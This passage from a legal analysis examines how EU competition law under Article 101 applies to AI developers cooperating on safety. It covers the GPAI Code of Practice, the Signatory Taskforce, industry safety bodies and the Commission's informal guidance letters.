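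The EU is also less free to hand powers to private bodies. In *Meroni* (1958), a case about private bodies that ran a scrap-metal scheme for the steel industry, the Court of Justice held that the Commission's predecessor could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, under strict supervision. An AI safety body might stay within those limits if it checked whether developers had completed an official list of tests, but probably not if it chose the dangers to test for and decided when a model was too dangerous to release.

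### Following the code alone

Commitment 8 of the code concerns who within a company manages systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A developer that reads this and puts a board committee in charge of oversight has made its own decision and needs no exception from Article 101. The same is true if 20 rivals do so, provided that each has responded separately to the official text.

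Signing the code should not change this. A company signs by sending a form to the Commission. It does not have to promise its rivals anything and can leave without their consent.

### Agreeing how to apply it

Signatories take a greater risk if they settle the meaning of the code among themselves. They already have an official place to discuss it, the Signatory Taskforce. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, explains that the AI Office chairs the taskforce, calls its meetings and publishes summaries, and that members can comment on draft guidance. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the taskforce discussed in July 2026 how information about how models behave in real use could supplement tests before release.

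If the AI Office listens to the companies and then issues its own guidance, the decision is the Commission's, and each company can follow it alone. The position is different if the companies leave the meeting with an agreement. For example, the code requires them to give appropriate resources, including computing power, to the staff who manage risk. Suppose the signatories agreed that nobody needed to devote more than 1% of its computing power to this. A developer that had planned to devote 3%, and to advertise this to cautious customers, would lose its reason to do so.

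The Lithuanian notaries' chamber also presented its fee decisions as clarifications of official rules, and the ministry's supervision did not make them lawful. Having an official chair the discussions would not make the AI companies' agreement lawful either, although it might reduce the fine.

The fact that 1% was enough to comply with the code would not be a defence either. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Companies can infringe Article 101 by agreeing to do only what the law requires, since customers may want more.

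An agreement that each company would spend at least 1% would be easier to defend. It would leave the companies free to compete by spending more, and they could cite the code as evidence that their objective was public. They would still have to explain why they needed to agree on a figure themselves when they could have asked the AI Office to set one.

### Agreeing to do more than the code requires

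The code offers the least support for an agreement that goes beyond it, such as a rule that members may use only evaluators the Forum has approved. The companies could cite the AI Act to show that reducing systemic risk is a legitimate objective. But neither the Act nor the code would authorise them to exclude other evaluators. A challenger could also cite the Commission's finding that the code is adequate and ask why the companies needed anything stricter.

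The French pharmacists' order faced a similar objection when it prohibited discounts that the legislature had allowed. The AI companies would have a better answer, because the Commission assessed whether the code covers the duties in the Act, not whether any further precaution could be worthwhile. If a new model showed an unexpected ability to design pathogens, the companies could reasonably argue that the experts had not foreseen it. They would have to prove this with their own evidence, because the code would not prove it.

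Some rivals have made joint commitments outside the code. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan with the White House that focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If they carried out the plan in a way that restricted competition in the EU, the American government's involvement would not take their conduct outside Article 101. The code could support their case only where its commitments overlap with the plan's.

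### Changes that would take a body's rules outside Article 101

An industry body's rules would fall outside Article 101 only if a public authority made the real decision. A law would have to give the body its task and set public-interest criteria, and officials would have to approve each rule before it took effect. The Italian lawyers' council worked in much this way when it drafted fees for a minister who could amend them.

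An AI safety body might propose tests for biological and cyber risks. The law would require the body to consider the severity of each risk and the scientific evidence, and the AI Office could rewrite or reject any proposal. The AI Office would have to review each proposal properly, which the Italian ministry does not seem to have done with the haulage committee's figures.

A legal task alone would not be enough, as the case of the Portuguese accountants' order shows. Of the three changes, official approval is probably the most important, as it was in the case on Italian lawyers' fees.

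The EU would need new legislation to create such a body, but the Forum could take the simpler route of proposing its tests as an update to the code. The AI Office has said it will review the code at least every two years, which means by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. If the tests became part of the code, the AI Office would invite signatories to sign the new version, and each could decide separately. The Forum would lose control over the wording and timing, but its members would no longer need an agreement among themselves.

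### Changes that would only strengthen a plea

If an industry body kept the final decision, its rules would remain subject to Article 101, but other changes could make the public-interest exception easier to prove. The most useful would be to give independent members a majority on its board, because a court would be less suspicious of the board's choice of evaluators. The body would still not be a public authority, because no public institution would have conferred its power or controlled its decisions.

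Criteria written into legislation help show that a body acts for the state or the EU. Criteria that the body writes for itself, like those the Court required of the skating and football federations, only help it avoid a finding of restriction by object. Review by a court or an independent appeal panel has a similar effect but does not amount to public control, as the Bulgarian and Lithuanian cases show.

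The Forum's admission criteria leave smaller developers with no say in rules that might later become an industry standard. Admitting them would make the process fairer and extend the tests to more models. But if nearly every developer joined, an evaluator without approval would have almost no customers. A body that opened its membership would therefore also need to let any competent evaluator apply for approval.

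None of these changes would make a limit on AI capabilities lawful if a court classified it as a restriction by object. If the Commission set the same limit itself, under a law that allowed it to, Article 101 would not apply to the limit.

### Asking the Commission in advance

A body that kept control of its rules could ask the Commission for advice before adopting a new rule. The *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) provides for guidance letters on how Articles 101 and 102 apply in individual cases. Whether the Forum may plead the public-interest exception is an unresolved question of this kind.

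The Commission has used the procedure at least twice. Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* describes the first two letters, one on a plan to help European ports switch to battery-electric equipment for moving containers and one on a group that would negotiate patent licences for the car industry. The law firm Steptoe, in *Guidance in Uncharted Territory*, groups them with a Commission opinion on farming, which had a different legal basis, and takes the three cases to show that competitors may act together where their goals fit EU policy priorities. AI safety could qualify as such a priority, since the EU has legislated on it.

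The Forum should ask specifically about the public-interest exception. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*, the Commission in 2025 assessed cooperation that would, among other things, reduce pesticide use, and considered whether consumers would receive a fair share of the benefits. This is the Article 101(3) approach, which suits greener products better than it suits the Forum's safety aim.

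Guidance may also come too late for a developer that wants to release a new model, since each of the first two letters took about six to seven months, according to Mondaq's *First informal guidance letters on sustainability related agreements*. The Forum could reduce the delay by sending a complete draft of the rule with its supporting evidence. It could not rely on the AI Office's support instead, because the Office may be convinced that a test improves safety without having considered how the test affects competition between evaluators.

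A favourable letter would be informal advice, and a court could still disagree with it. It would also cover only the rule the Forum described. If the Forum told the Commission that any qualified evaluator could apply, and its board later closed the list, the letter would no longer help.
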